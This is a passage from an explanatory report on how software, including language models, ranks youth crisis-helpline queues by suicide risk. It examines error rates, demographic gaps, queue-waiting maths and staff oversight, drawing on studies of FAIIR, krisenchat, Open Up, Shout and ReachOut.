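People in the medium group may talk about suicide less directly. FAIIR also receives the priority level as input, so it may have learned to expect suicide less often there. Whatever the reason, a service that used FAIIR to look for young people the algorithm had ranked too low would be searching the group where the tool misses most.

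#### What fixed categories leave out

In May 2026, Badawi and colleagues published a follow-up on the limits of a fixed list of issues. With experienced responders at Kids Help Phone, they expanded the 19 labels to 39, then asked Llama 3, a large language model, to label 129 conversations that three experts had each labelled independently. The model found 67% of the labels that all three experts had ranked in their top two, but only 40% of the labels that at least one expert had chosen. Just over half of the responses in the expert survey agreed that the longer list captured the subtle details of conversations.

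The researchers also had the model describe each conversation in up to five short phrases of its own. Experts judged 81% of these phrases accurate overall, 94% for conversations about suicide and 61% for those about online exploitation. Some phrases described problems that even the longer list of labels didn't cover, such as forced marriage, running away from home, and the after-effects of Canada's residential schools for Indigenous children.

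These gaps matter for triage if a service ranks its queue by suicide risk alone. All four parts of Crisis Text Line's definition of imminent risk concern suicide. A girl who expects her family to force her into a marriage this week may be in serious danger without any thought of suicide. If the training label is "imminent risk", her contact counts as not high-risk, and a test would mark the software as correct for putting her behind others. The sensitivity figure would leave out her case because it covers only the dangers that the label includes.

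### Large language models on helpline conversations

The ranking systems that services have described were trained on labelled contacts. A large language model can rate a conversation from written instructions without this training, so it would suit a small helpline with few labelled records.

The closest test of this on a youth service gave poor results. In *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) tested Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from 2023, on 100 counselling histories from krisenchat, a German text line for people up to the age of 25. They selected 25 histories from each of four risk levels. Four counsellors from the service's suicide prevention unit rated each history on a 16-item scale of risk factors, such as hopelessness and previous attempts, and the model completed the same scale.

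With instructions alone, the model identified 6% of the very-high-risk cases and 5% of the high-risk ones. Adding worked examples to the instructions raised these figures to 31% and 48%. At the moderate level, its ratings were little better than chance. In one case, its output stated that a user had confirmed having a suicide plan, but its conclusion was that the user had not expressed suicidal thoughts.

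Two features of the test may make the model look worse than it would be in a queue. The model had to choose the exact risk level, so rating a very-high-risk girl "high" counted as a miss, even though she would still have been near the front. It also saw only five excerpts from each history for each question, although the histories often ran to hundreds of messages. The experts also disagreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.91 for low risk but only 0.63 for high risk.

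A more recent test, on phone calls to a general helpline, had much better results. Ma, El Hachem and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, used transcripts from Lebanon's national suicide prevention line, where operators ask callers standard questions about suicidal thoughts. The researchers classed a call as high-risk if the caller had a method, an intention to act or a plan. Unlike the krisenchat team, they trained the models further on the helpline's own labelled calls.

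The test set contained 60 calls, 18 of them high-risk:

- The best model for English translations of the calls found 16 of the 18 and raised six false alarms.
- The best model for the original Arabic found 12 and raised three false alarms.
- Before the extra training, the same Arabic model had found none.

With so few calls, the ranges of uncertainty for sensitivity are wide, at 67% to 97% for the English model and 44% to 84% for the Arabic model. In the test, where 30% of the calls were high-risk, 73% of the English model's flags were correct. With the same error rates, the invented service with 50 people at imminent risk among 1,000 contacts would get about 44 correct flags and 136 false alarms, so about a quarter of its flags would be correct.

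Ma and colleagues also found that summary scores can hide a useless model. One of their models flagged nobody and another flagged everybody, yet both scored between 34 and 41 out of 100 on a common combined measure, so a service that saw only that score could not tell which of the two it had.

The best models in the Lebanese test identified high-risk calls more accurately than calls with milder suicidal thoughts. Ma and colleagues say this is because people usually state a plan directly, while milder suicidal thoughts sound much like general distress. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review that doesn't cover helpline contacts, describes a related weakness in four studies, in which chatbots matched clinical benchmarks fairly well at very low and very high risk but failed in between. On a helpline, this middle group includes teenagers who hint at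 suicide without saying so.

Gao, Fu and colleagues (2025) also studied young people, though not helpline callers, in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Spontaneous Speech-Based Suicide Risk Detection*. They won a research competition to identify adolescents at risk of suicide from speech recordings, with an accuracy of 74%.

The helpline tests used open models from 2023 and 2024, and the strongest 2026 systems may do better. Error rates are also hard to compare across the tests because each one defined risk differently.

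| Test | What counted as a case | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadbent and colleagues, neural network | Moderate risk or above | 62% | 93% | 60% |
| Obadinma and colleagues, threshold 0.25 | "Suicide" label | 87% | Not reported | 63% |
| Thomas and colleagues, with worked examples | Very high risk on a 16-item scale | 31% | 92% | Not reported |
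| Ma and colleagues, English translation | Method, intention or plan | 89% | 86% | 73% |
| Ma and colleagues, Arabic | Method, intention or plan | 67% | 93% | 80% |

### Why test results may not hold in service

All the helpline tests in the table ran the software on text from completed conversations. Ma and colleagues' Arabic transcripts had a median length of 732 words, and much of what a caller reveals comes in answer to an operator's questions. A system that ranks contacts may have only three short messages to work with. None of these tests measured how much sensitivity falls when a model is given only the opening messages, although researchers could test this by cutting the same transcripts down to those messages.

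The conversations in a test can also differ from those in a queue. Liu, Peach and colleagues (2021), in *Listening to Mental Health Crisis Needs at Scale*, studied conversations at Shout but left out the shortest and longest, almost a third of the total. Their study examined conversation structure and texters' characteristics, not triage, but they noted that the longest conversations typically involve very high risk. A triage test with the same filter would leave out many of the people it most needed to include. Ma and colleagues included only calls of five to ten minutes.

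Simulated messages avoid the privacy problem but are much easier to classify. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) describes 1,800 messages that the company Verily generated with language models, half of them about a crisis. About 91% of the crisis messages stated the risk explicitly, and under 9% used slang or disguised wording. Two clinicians agreed almost perfectly (0.99) on which messages were about a crisis, while krisenchat's counsellors agreed far less when judging real high-risk histories. Software that does well on such simulated messages may still miss a teenager who writes indirectly.

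Slang also changes after a model is trained. Obadinma and colleagues tested FAIIR on 84,832 conversations from the months after its training data ended. It found 79% of the labels on average, compared with 81% before. The small drop is reassuring, but the test covered only about eight months in 2023, and an average across 19 labels could hide a larger drop for one of them. Badawi and colleagues leave it to future research to study how well their method keeps up with young people's language.

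The figures exclude people who leave the queue before a counsellor answers. Others stop replying partway through the conversation, so the counsellor has to rate them on partial information. This happened in 25 of the 65 conversations that Broadbent and colleagues' reviewers re-read. The researchers did not report how often it happened in the other conversations, so it isn't clear whether it makes disagreement more likely.

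Counsellors don't always ask about suicide either. Broadbent and colleagues cite research finding that staff on US telephone crisis lines did not assess suicide risk in over half of calls. In the Lebanese data, only 280 of the 528 transcripts with clear labels had a record for all five questions about suicidal thoughts. Some of those gaps are legitimate, because the questionnaire lets operators skip questions that earlier answers make unnecessary.

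A counsellor who doesn't ask about suicide plans may record a young person who has one as low-risk. A test that relies on this record then counts the software's correct flag as a false alarm. Finding such errors requires someone to re-read a sample of conversations, including those where the software and the counsellor agreed.

### Whose contacts the software misjudges

An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose that, of the 50 people at imminent risk in the invented example, 40 write in English and 10 in French. If the software flags 36 of the English speakers and 7 of the French speakers, its sensitivity is still 86% (43 of 50), but it has missed one in ten English speakers and three in ten French speakers.

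FAIIR's developers have published the most detailed breakdown, covering gender, sexual orientation, ethnicity and other aspects of identity, including disability. FAIIR found about 85% of the correct labels for most groups, and Obadinma and colleagues concluded that it was unbiased. The evidence is weaker than that:

- The breakdown combines all 19 labels. FAIIR could miss more "Suicide" conversations in one group and still have a similar average.
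- Some groups are very small. The test included 19 conversations with people who identified as disabled, 17 with deaf people and 10 with people who identified as First Nations. For First Nations users, FAIIR found 73% of the labels, but with 10 conversations the gap could be chance. The result for people with an invisible disability, 85%, is more solid because it covers 1,095 conversations.
- Only 17% of service users answered the demographic survey. FAIIR did slightly better on their conversations than on conversations in general, so results for people who skipped the survey may be worse.
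- The researchers report a p-value below 0.001 as evidence that the groups did not differ. A value that low normally indicates a difference.

FAIIR's labels were correct 51% of the time for African or Caribbean users, the lowest rate for any ethnic group, compared with 57% for users of European ancestry. It found the same share of the correct labels for both groups, so the gap comes from incorrect labels it added. The gap could reflect how these users write or which issues they raise, but the researchers did not investigate it.

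The other tests give less information about demographic groups. Broadbent and colleagues had no demographic data. Thomas and colleagues included only female users aged 14 and over, partly because they made up more than 85% of the service's contacts, so the results may not apply to boys or non-binary young people. None of the tests in the table reports error rates by age, although 11-year-olds and 24-year-olds write very differently. The Trevor Project compared demographic groups but gave no error rates for any of them.

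There is just as little evidence on language. Ma and colleagues found no loss from translating Arabic calls into English, but their sample was too small to detect a difference between the two languages. They also did not check how accurately the speech recognition software transcribed the Lebanese dialect, including when callers were crying. They note that the published analysis of Sahar, a helpline that answers in Hebrew and Arabic, covers only its Hebrew chats. Kids Help Phone's priority flag uses separate English and French word lists, and neither list has a published error rate. None of these researchers compared error rates between dialects of English.

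Surveys can't reliably fill these gaps. At Shout, about 14% of texters completed one, and 6.2% of those who did said they had an autism diagnosis. Liu and colleagues applied a model to the conversations and estimated that 1.3% of all texters had a diagnosis. Autistic texters may be more likely to answer the survey. The model may also have undercounted them because it relied heavily on words such as "autism", which many autistic people would have no reason to use in a crisis conversation.

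Measuring sensitivity for one group to within about ten percentage points takes roughly 50 high-risk contacts from that group. If 5% of contacts are high-risk, that means rating about 1,000 contacts. This could be difficult for deaf or First Nations users, but not for language groups, because the language is visible in the messages. Kids Help Phone receives enough texts that it could probably produce a figure for French speakers from a single year's records.

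## What happens to a young person whose contact is misrouted?

A service misroutes a contact when it assigns the wrong priority or sends the contact to the wrong person or service. Four such errors have different consequences for the young person and for everyone else in the queue.

| Error | Effect on the young person | Effect on others waiting |
|---|---|---|
| A high-risk contact ranked low | Waits behind people whose messages sounded more urgent, and may leave before a counsellor answers | People ranked above her reach a counsellor sooner |
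| A low-risk contact ranked high | Reaches a counsellor sooner than she needed to | Everyone in the standard queue waits longer, including people in danger whom the software missed |
| A contact sent to the wrong service | Talks to someone who isn't equipped to help, or has to start again elsewhere | The wrong service spends time on her, and the right one may have to spend it again |
| A high-risk contact answered but not escalated | The conversation ends while she is still in danger | Little or none |

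Software alone can misroute a contact. A failure to escalate always involves staff as well, although a low risk score can contribute to it.

### How much longer a missed contact waits

Suppose a service receives 10 contacts an hour and can handle 12.5. Even with this spare capacity, a queue forms because contacts arrive at irregular intervals and some conversations run long. In the standard queueing theory formulas for the average wait, λ is the number of contacts arriving per hour, μ is the number the service can handle per hour, ρ = λ ÷ μ is the share of capacity in use, and p is the share of contacts that the software flags.

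- In order of arrival, everyone waits ρ ÷ [μ(1 − ρ)].
- With a priority queue, flagged contacts wait ρ ÷ [μ(1 − pρ)].
- With a priority queue, all other contacts wait ρ ÷ [μ(1 − pρ)(1 − ρ)].

In *Priority queues*, Virtamo derives the general version by adding up what each person has to wait for. Someone the software has flagged waits for a counsellor to finish the current conversation, then for the flagged people who arrived earlier. Someone it has not flagged waits for everyone already in the queue and for every flagged person who arrives while she is waiting.

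In the example, ρ is 0.8 and the service handles one contact every 4.8 minutes on average. If it answers contacts in order of arrival, everyone waits an average of 19.2 minutes. The table shows what happens when the software flags different shares of the contacts. The 13.8% share comes from the invented service, where the software flagged 138 of 1,000 daily contacts.

| Share of contacts flagged | Average wait if flagged (minutes) | Average wait if not flagged (minutes) |
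|---|---|---|
| None (order of arrival) | – | 19.2 |
| 13.8% | 4.3 | 21.6 |
| 30% | 5.1 | 25.3 |
| 60% | 7.4 | 36.9 |

When the software flags 13.8% of contacts, it catches 43 of the 50 people at imminent risk, and the average wait for all 50 falls from 19.2 minutes to 6.7. But each of the seven it misses waits 21.6 minutes, which is 2.4 minutes longer than with no software and 17 minutes longer than if it had flagged them. When it flags 60% of contacts, a missed contact waits almost twice as long as with no software, and flagged contacts save less time than they do at 13.8%.

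Misrouting also does more harm when the service is busier, which is when ranking helps most. If the same service received 12 contacts an hour instead of 10, people would wait 115 minutes on average in order of arrival. With 13.8% flagged, flagged contacts would wait about 5 minutes and everyone else about 133. A rule that moves people up the queue after a maximum wait can limit the delay.

The formulas simplify a real crisis line in several ways:

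- **One counsellor.** The model treats the whole service as a single counsellor who finishes a conversation every 4.8 minutes. Lecture notes from the Technion, an Israeli university, give a version for several counsellors. With ten counsellors and conversations averaging 48 minutes, the capacity is the same but the waits are about half as long: 9.8 minutes in order of arrival, 2.2 if flagged and 11.0 if not. A missed contact still waits five times as long as a flagged one.
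- **Steady, random arrivals.** Real demand rises and falls through the day. Chiang, Law and Yip (2024), in *Using Discrete-Event Simulation to Model Web-Based Crisis Counseling Service Operation*, rejected the standard formulas for this reason when they studied Open Up, a free text service in Hong Kong for people aged 11 to 35. They simulated its queue instead.
- **Conversations of similar length.** The model uses one exponential distribution for everyone, with many short conversations and a few very long ones. At Open Up, high-risk and crisis conversations lasted 92 minutes on average and low-risk ones 50. Answering the longest conversations first raises the average wait across the whole queue. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare make the general point that priority can change the overall average when the groups take different amounts of time.
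- **Nobody leaves.** Everyone in the model waits until a counsellor answers, however long it takes.

### People who leave before a counsellor answers

Between October 2018 and November 2020, 103,585 people accepted Open Up's terms of service and asked for a chat. Of these, 43,506 (42%) left before a counsellor took their case. Some may have felt better or found help elsewhere, but the service could not tell them apart from people who gave up in distress.

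Chiang and colleagues' simulation of November 2020, which closely matched the share of visitors who reached a counsellor that month, suggests that most people leave if they have to wait. Of 6,884 people who accepted the terms, 2,802 got a counsellor immediately, 599 waited until one was free, and 3,482 left. About six in seven of those who had to wait never spoke to anyone.

In the same simulation, Open Up met its pledge of an 85% chance of an answer within ten minutes, but that chance applied only to people who stayed in the queue. A service can therefore report short waits while half the people who ask for help leave without it, and its waiting times look better when people give up sooner.

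Returning users waited about one and a half times as long as new ones before giving up, so a teenager contacting the service for the first time, who doesn't yet know whether anyone will answer, is likely to leave sooner. In the queue example, the difference between waiting 4.3 minutes and 21.6 minutes could decide whether she talks to a counsellor at all. Nearly half of the simulated departures happened between 7pm and midnight.

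People who had left also slowed the queue. For much of this period, Open Up's system could not remove their contacts, so a counsellor had to open each one and fill in a survey before closing it. The system also counted these contacts when it told people their position in the queue, which may have led others to leave. In the simulation, removing them raised the share of visitors who reached a counsellor by about 4%.

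*Assessing Heterogeneity in Sentiment Changes in Text-Based Counseling* (Fu, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) excluded 149,739 of 222,005 Open Up sessions (67%) from November 2021 to June 2024 because they contained fewer than four message exchanges. The 67% figure is not an abandonment rate, since it includes people who opened a chat with no intention of talking and people who left soon after a counsellor had answered.

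None of these figures show what happened to the people who left. Open Up's satisfaction survey can't show it either, because few people answer it and those who never reached a counsellor have no conversation to rate. *What makes mental health and substance use services youth friendly?*, a review of the literature, warns that a young person's situation may worsen during a long wait, possibly to the point of a suicide attempt. That warning covers youth services in general, where people may wait for an appointment, so the risk from 20 minutes in a text queue is plausible but its size is unknown.

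### What a false alarm costs other people

Open Up also has one of the few public records of triage software going wrong in use. When the service opened, a chatbot asked people about their risk and used their answers to set their priority. It rated 1,530 of the 5,042 cases it screened, or 30%, as high-risk or crisis. Counsellors gave those ratings to 573 of the 55,037 cases they screened, or 1%.

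The chatbot and the counsellors screened different people, so the gap doesn't give an exact false alarm rate. But spot checks found some users overstating their condition to jump the queue, and staff were under heavy strain. Open Up suspended the chatbot in November 2019 and went back to serving people in order of arrival.

The chatbot rated another third of its cases as medium risk. If a service put everyone rated medium or above at the front, it would have flagged 63% of contacts, close to the last row of the queue table. A boy who played down his suicidal thoughts would then have waited behind people who exaggerated theirs.

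People who exaggerate their risk may still be in real distress, and a long wait gives them a reason to exaggerate. Any service that asks about risk before it ranks people faces this problem, and so does one that uses trigger words once users learn the words. People who answer honestly or say too little lose the most.

At busy times, a false alarm may also take up the time of two or three ordinary conversations until the counsellor realises that the rating is wrong. Yip, Chan and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Opportunities and Challenges of the First Three Years of Open Up* that counsellors talk to several people at once during these periods but give a high-risk or crisis case their full attention.

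Inflated ratings can also distort a service's results. Yip and colleagues report that 85.3% of high-risk and crisis cases ended at a lower risk level than their peak during the session, and they treat this as a sign that the service works. Those levels were reached in 3.6% of sessions in their data, but in only 0.65% of cases in the year after the chatbot's suspension. The chatbot therefore probably produced many of the earlier ratings, and in some of those cases the counsellor may have corrected an exaggerated rating rather than made a young person safer.

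### Contacts sent to the wrong service

The 988 Lifeline directs texts by area code, so a student who has kept her old number may reach a centre in the state she left. The counsellor there can still talk to her about suicide, but will know less about help near her. If the counsellor passes her on, she has to explain herself to a second stranger, and some people will stop replying at that point. A young person can also be passed on because the counsellor doesn't speak their language. Open Up avoids this by employing only counsellors who work in all three of its languages.

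Rules that divert particular groups also carry a risk. Returning users took up a large share of Open Up's time, so Chiang and colleagues proposed sending them to a separate care programme at busy hours. They estimated this would free nearly 40% of capacity. The estimate is shaky because it comes from the gap between forecast and actual demand, and actual demand fell within the forecast's range of uncertainty.

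Counsellors rated 0.78% of returning users as high-risk or in crisis, compared with 0.62% of new users, a difference that could be due to chance. Software that treated previous contact as a sign of low urgency would therefore misroute some high-risk users. Chiang and colleagues say the service would need a valid way to screen for risk before diverting anyone.

#### The 988 option for LGBTQ+ youth

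Until July 2025, young people could press 3 when they called 988, or text PRIDE, to reach counsellors trained in supporting LGBTQ+ youth. The US government then closed this separate service, and the same people were sent to the general service. This change was a decision by officials, not a software error, and it affected the whole group at once.

988's LGBTQ+ option had received 1.6 million contacts, about half of them answered by the Trevor Project, according to *988's LGBTQ+ hotline to relaunch this year* (WTOP News, 2026). It accounted for 9% of calls to 988 and 19% of texts, according to KFF figures cited in *988 mental health crisis line evolves nationally states seek stable funding* (Georgetown University Center for Children and Families, 2025). The administration said the general service would help everyone, including LGBTQ+ youth.

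It is hard to establish whether that was an adequate replacement. *HHS to restore LGBTQ youth 988 services by year end* (Canady) reports a warning from Christine Yu Moutier of the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention that counsellors without the right training may miss suicide risk. She added that misgendering or rejecting a young person during a crisis can damage their trust long after the call. These are an expert's judgements, and there appear to be no published figures on how many young people stopped contacting 988 during the closure or what happened to them.

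Helplines matter to LGBTQ+ young people. The Trevor Project has followed nearly 1,700 LGBTQ+ people aged 13 to 24 since 2023. During a suicidal crisis, 30% turned to a suicide helpline and 32% turned to nobody, according to HealthDay's *Discrimination Fuels Mental Health Crisis Among LGBTQ+ Youth, National Report Finds* (2026).

The government restored the option on 30 September 2026, more than 14 months after closing it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *988 crisis line restores LGBTQ+ youth specialized support* (2026). KFF's *988’s LGBTQ Service Rebounds After a Year-Long Trump Administration Shut Down* (2026) reported that its use had rebounded quickly by December. The rebound shows that demand for the specialised service persisted, but not whether its users had used the general line or other helplines, or gone without help, during the closure.

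The restored service may also differ from the old one. In June, WTOP News reported that only active members of the 988 network could apply to run it. This shut out the Trevor Project, which was inactive only because the government had closed the option. The Advocate's *Trump restores 988 LGBTQ+ youth crisis line* (2026) reports that the health department cited "gender ideology extremism" when a reporter asked what transgender callers could expect. A transgender teenager who presses 3 may therefore reach a counsellor working under different rules from those in 2025.

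### Answered, but not escalated

A short wait doesn't protect a girl if the counsellor doesn't recognise that she is in danger. Suppose the software ranks her correctly, a volunteer counsellor answers within a minute, and she says she feels better and wants to sleep. If the volunteer doesn't ask about a plan, or accepts a vague answer, the conversation ends without a supervisor getting involved, she is left alone, and the service doesn't know where she is.

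The people still waiting are no worse off, and the next one may even reach a counsellor sooner because the conversation was short. The queue figures will look good, since the service flagged the young person and answered her quickly. The error becomes visible only if someone rereads the conversation or she contacts the service again.

Open Up built software to make this error less likely. The software repeatedly estimates the person's risk during the conversation, based on what they say about suicidal thoughts, plans, access to means, daily functioning and support. It shows the counsellor a red flag if the risk level reaches high or crisis, and the counsellor can change the level. A duty officer on each shift deals with people at immediate risk. Yip and colleagues describe the design but don't report how often the software misses someone, and a counsellor who sees no red flag may be reassured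 by that.

Many conversations also end before anyone can decide. Fu and colleagues used a language model to track whether people's messages became more positive or negative during each of 6,207 first-time sessions. Messages grew steadily more negative in 18% of sessions, while in 63% they became more negative and then recovered. People who left abruptly had almost ten times the odds of being in the group that got worse rather than the group that recovered.

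This doesn't prove that leaving made them feel worse. Some may have left because the conversation was going badly, and others may have left before they would have started to feel better. Either way, the counsellor has bleak last messages from someone who has stopped replying, and may only be able to do nothing or send someone to find them.

### A police or ambulance visit the young person did not want

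After a contact is flagged in the queue, a supervisor decides whether to send the police to the person's home. A false alarm therefore leads to a visit only if staff also misjudge the risk or cannot rule it out. The second is more likely when the person stops replying. For example, a boy might exaggerate to get a quicker answer, then put his phone away when his mother comes in. The supervisor would see an alarming message, a high-risk flag and no reply, and might reasonably call the police.

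The officers' visit may frighten him. It also reveals to his parents a conversation he had kept private, and if someone at home is hurting him, that person learns about it too. He may also decide never to contact a crisis line again, which could matter a great deal because 45.5% of the Open Up users who answered its survey had never sought help from anyone else about the problem they discussed.

An emergency visit can be the right decision even when the young person doesn't want it. An ambulance may save the life of a girl who plans to kill herself tonight and refuses every other kind of help. To judge how much harm false alarms do, a service would need to separate visits like this from those where the person was never in immediate danger.

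Crisis Text Line and Kids Helpline publish counts of their escalations, but not how many the young person agreed to or how many were unnecessary. Wallace found that flagged conversations were more likely to end with a call to emergency services, but this doesn't show whether those calls were necessary. The software may have found people who needed help, the flag may have made staff quicker to call, or both.

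There is little direct evidence on how these visits affect young people, so the harms described here are mainly inferred from what a visit involves. Services could replace some of that inference with data by recording whether the young person consented, what the emergency crew found, and whether the young person contacted the service again.

### Has anyone died because of a triage error?

No publicly known investigation appears to have traced a death or injury to a crisis line's triage software. This is weak evidence that no such harm has happened, because a service rarely learns what became of someone who left the queue and may be unable to identify them. Open Up, for example, recognises returning users of its web chat only by a scrambled version of their internet address.

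An investigator who knew that a young person had contacted a crisis line would still need the software's score, the person's place in the queue and the time they left. The investigator would also have to consider what would have happened otherwise. In the queue example, a missed contact waits 2.4 minutes longer than it would without the software, and nobody could confidently attribute a death to that difference. The contact also waits 17 minutes longer than it would if correctly flagged. A death would be easier to attribute to that delay, but only if the service could reasonably have expected the software to flag the contact from what the person had written.

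Studies of whole services can't show what happens to young people whose contacts are misrouted. WTOP News noted that the 988 Lifeline has a reputation for reducing suicide deaths among teenagers and young adults, but any such reduction would reflect the line as a whole, and its routing doesn't rank people by danger. To find out whether its software contributes to deaths, a service would have to keep the scores and waiting times of people who left and, where the law allows, compare them with death and hospital records.

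## What do counsellors, supervisors and clinicians do when software ranks the queue?

When software ranks the queue, staff still hold the conversations, judge the risk and make the emergency calls. They can also correct a bad ranking, but only if someone sees the queue while people are waiting and has the power to change the order. Services publish much less about these powers than about their software.

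| | Crisis Text Line | Shout | Childline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the ranking? | Probably supervisors; counsellors did not in 2016 | No published account | No published account of any ranking software |
| Who can change it? | Probably supervisors | No published account | No published account |
| Who watches unflagged contacts? | No clear account | No published account | No published account |
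| Who decides on escalation? | Clinical supervisor | Clinical supervisors and a safeguarding team | Volunteers consult a manager; it is unclear who has the final say |
| Whose ratings retrain the model? | Volunteer counsellors' | No published account | No published account |

### Powers over the queue

Crisis Text Line's volunteers have little control over whom they help. By 2016 they took whichever texter the software had ranked first. Under the organization's *Code of Conduct*, they must transfer a texter they know personally, but they must not transfer conversations excessively or close one without assessing the texter's safety.

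Accounts of what supervisors can do are harder to reconcile. Counseling Today reported in 2021 that supervisors triage incoming texts themselves, assigning the people in greatest need at once while others wait for the next free volunteer. In *Complete Interview with Dena Trujillo (Crisis Text Line)*, Trujillo told Edwards that volunteers work in the background to identify people at imminent risk, and that AI helps staff with triage. The simplest explanation is that software sets the order and staff can override it by assigning a texter by hand. The service has not published how often they do.

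Each supervisor monitors between three and 20 live conversations, and one with 15 on screen has little time to read messages from people the software has ranked low. Crisis Text Line's job listing *Crisis Counselor Supervisor (Full-Time)* also includes emergency interventions, live feedback to volunteers and extra shifts when volume is unusually high, but not reordering the queue. Another of its listings, *Crisis Counselor Supervisor*, adds taking over conversations when needed.

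Mental Health Innovations, the charity that owns Shout, describes three levels of risk management in its *Trustees’ Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2023): an algorithm that moves urgent texts to the top of the queue, volunteers who assess risk, and clinical supervisors who monitor conversations around the clock. Only the algorithm acts before a conversation starts, and the charity does not describe anyone reading the texts it ranks lower. Shout licenses its platform from Crisis Text Line and may need its help to change how the ranking works.

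Shout employed more than 30 clinicians at the end of 2023. If 30 of them worked full time and only supervised, about seven would be on duty at any moment. The service took about 1,600 conversations a day, so at 45 minutes each, about 50 would be in progress at once. Each supervisor would watch about seven conversations on average, and more in the late evening, when Shout is busiest. Imperial College London's *Can artificial intelligence improve mental health support services?* describes software that would flag high-risk conversations for these clinicians, but only as a future aid.

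Childline's volunteers work in the same room as their managers, with about ten volunteers on shift at each location. When the New Statesman visited in 2026, a volunteer raised a hand a minute into a call and a manager came over to consult. There appears to be no public account of whether software ranks the children who are waiting.

Shout's supervisors have a direct line to the emergency services. The service made 7,100 emergency interventions in 2023, about 1.2% of its conversations. After the NSPCC audited its safeguarding that year, the charity planned changes to how staff handle these cases on the platform.

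Volunteers influence the ranking in one indirect way, because Crisis Text Line retrains the model on their survey answers. The service does not describe supervisors checking these answers first, so a new volunteer's wrong rating may count as much as an experienced volunteer's correct one.

### Volunteers and professionals

Shout trains its volunteers for 25 hours and Crisis Text Line for just over 30. Childline's training lasts 12 weeks, but the total hours are unclear. Crisis Text Line's supervisors need at least three years of professional crisis experience. Shout's trainees also practise with a simulator in which generative AI plays the texter. Mental Health Innovations' *Two million Shout conversations* reports that almost all of those who used it said it had helped them practise. This is evidence of their confidence more than of their skill in judging risk.

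Experience doesn't reliably make up for short training. *Adapting from Downturns* (Nguyen, Olson and colleagues, 2026) used more than 1.5 million Crisis Text Line conversations from 2015 to 2020. Olson works for the service. A language model scored how well each conversation ended from 1 to 5, with low scores when the texter left abruptly. Its scores agreed with human judgements 94% of the time.

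They then compared the first 50 and latest 50 conversations of volunteers who had at least 125. Scores rose on average, but 36% of these volunteers did not improve. Only 23% of all volunteers had more than 125 conversations, so most texters' counsellors may have had less practice than the volunteers compared here. The scores also measure how a conversation ended, which is only loosely related to how well the volunteer assessed risk.

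The platform assigned texters to volunteers at random, so easier cases do not explain why some volunteers did better. The ranking therefore determined when a texter reached a counsellor, but not which one. A girl at imminent risk could reach the front of the queue within seconds and then talk to someone on their first shift. A service could send its most urgent contacts to its most experienced staff, but fewer people would then handle the hardest conversations.

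#### Shout's professional service in Sussex

The NHS mental health trust in Sussex began offering Shout through its own keyword in 2022. In 2025 it moved to Shout's "clinical model", in which mental health professionals answer the texts instead of volunteers. Vicki Moore, the trust's project manager, told Mental Health Innovations that it made the change because of national direction, growing local demand and the strength of the partnership.

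NHS England specified that every local health board should provide a 24-hour crisis text service from April 2025, according to Imperial College London's *Digital mental health support in the UK is vital*.

Moore did not blame the volunteers. In Sussex, 60% of texters had felt calmer after using the volunteer service, compared with 58% nationally. The trust has not published a comparison of the two models in Sussex on texters' ratings or on how often staff misjudged risk.

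Ten NHS areas now use the clinical model. Mental Health Innovations reports that in Birmingham and Solihull, which launched it in August 2025, professionals answered 87% of 1,048 conversations within 15 minutes during the first six months. Over half the messages came from people aged 14 to 24. The charity has not said whether the algorithm also ranks texts for the professionals. Sussex averages about ten conversations a day, so a queue would rarely form there unless the same staff also serve other areas.

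Professionals probably assess risk better than people with 25 hours of training, but this can't be confirmed from the published figures. Nguyen and colleagues cite research showing that many psychotherapists also fail to improve with experience. Replacing volunteers everywhere would be expensive. Shout's volunteers gave 194,000 hours in 2023, equal to about 120 full-time staff, or four times the number of clinicians the service employed.

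### ReachOut: a to-do list for forum moderators

Crisis lines have published little on how staff behave with and without a ranking. The closest evidence on young people comes from a forum run by ReachOut.com, an Australian mental health service. The forum is for people aged 14 to 25, and paid staff and trained young volunteers moderate it. Milne, McCabe and Calvo (2019), in *Improving Moderator Responsiveness in Online Peer Support Through Automated Triage*, tested software that sorted each new post into one of four levels:

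- **Green:** other forum members can deal with the post.
- **Amber:** the post is important but not urgent, and a moderator should reply if nobody else does.
- **Red:** a moderator should reply as soon as possible, probably because the author is in distress.
- **Crisis:** the author or someone they know is at risk of harm, and the moderator may need to escalate.

A sidebar to-do list showed moderators the crisis, red and amber posts that no moderator had answered, and each post displayed its level. Moderators could therefore see the ranking and read everything the software had marked green, which Crisis Text Line's volunteers could not do with their queue in 2016.

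Three people labelled 1,227 posts. The researchers trained the software on 947 of them and tested it on the other 280, using the F-measure, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and is low if either is low. The software scored 0.84 at separating green posts from the rest, but only 0.60 at separating red and crisis posts from the rest. Errors in separating green posts matter more, because a post wrongly marked green never reaches the to-do list, while a crisis post wrongly marked amber still does.

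Milne and colleagues compared the four years before launch, nearly four months when moderators had the software but no guidance, and almost 11 months after a training session. They also ran the software on the older posts, so the same system labelled every post.

| Level | Median reply time before launch | After launch | After training | Share answered before launch | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
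| Crisis | 2 h 23 min | 47 min | 29 min | 81% | 82% |
| Red | 2 h 10 min | 42 min | 26 min | 76% | 80% |
| Amber | 2 h 9 min | 33 min | 30 min | 65% | 60% |
| Green | 38 min | 22 min | 33 min | 34% | 44% |

After training, moderators replied to crisis posts about five times as fast as before. The share of crisis posts they answered barely changed, because they had already been giving these posts priority without the software. In each period, nearly one crisis post in five received no moderator reply, though other forum members may have responded. The share of amber posts they answered fell, partly because they were trained to reply to these only when the community had not.

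Some of the improvement came from extra staff. New volunteers joined around the time of the training, and the number of moderators online was the strongest predictor of reply speed. But the largest falls in reply time came before these volunteers arrived, and the software still had a significant effect on amber and red posts after the researchers allowed for how busy the forum was. The evidence on crisis posts is less clear because the paper's abstract reports no significant separate effect of the software on their reply times, but its results section reports one.

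In the months without training, moderators answered 66% of red posts, down from 76%, and 22% of green posts, down from 34%, which is a warning to other services. Both shares recovered after the training, although the new volunteers probably helped.

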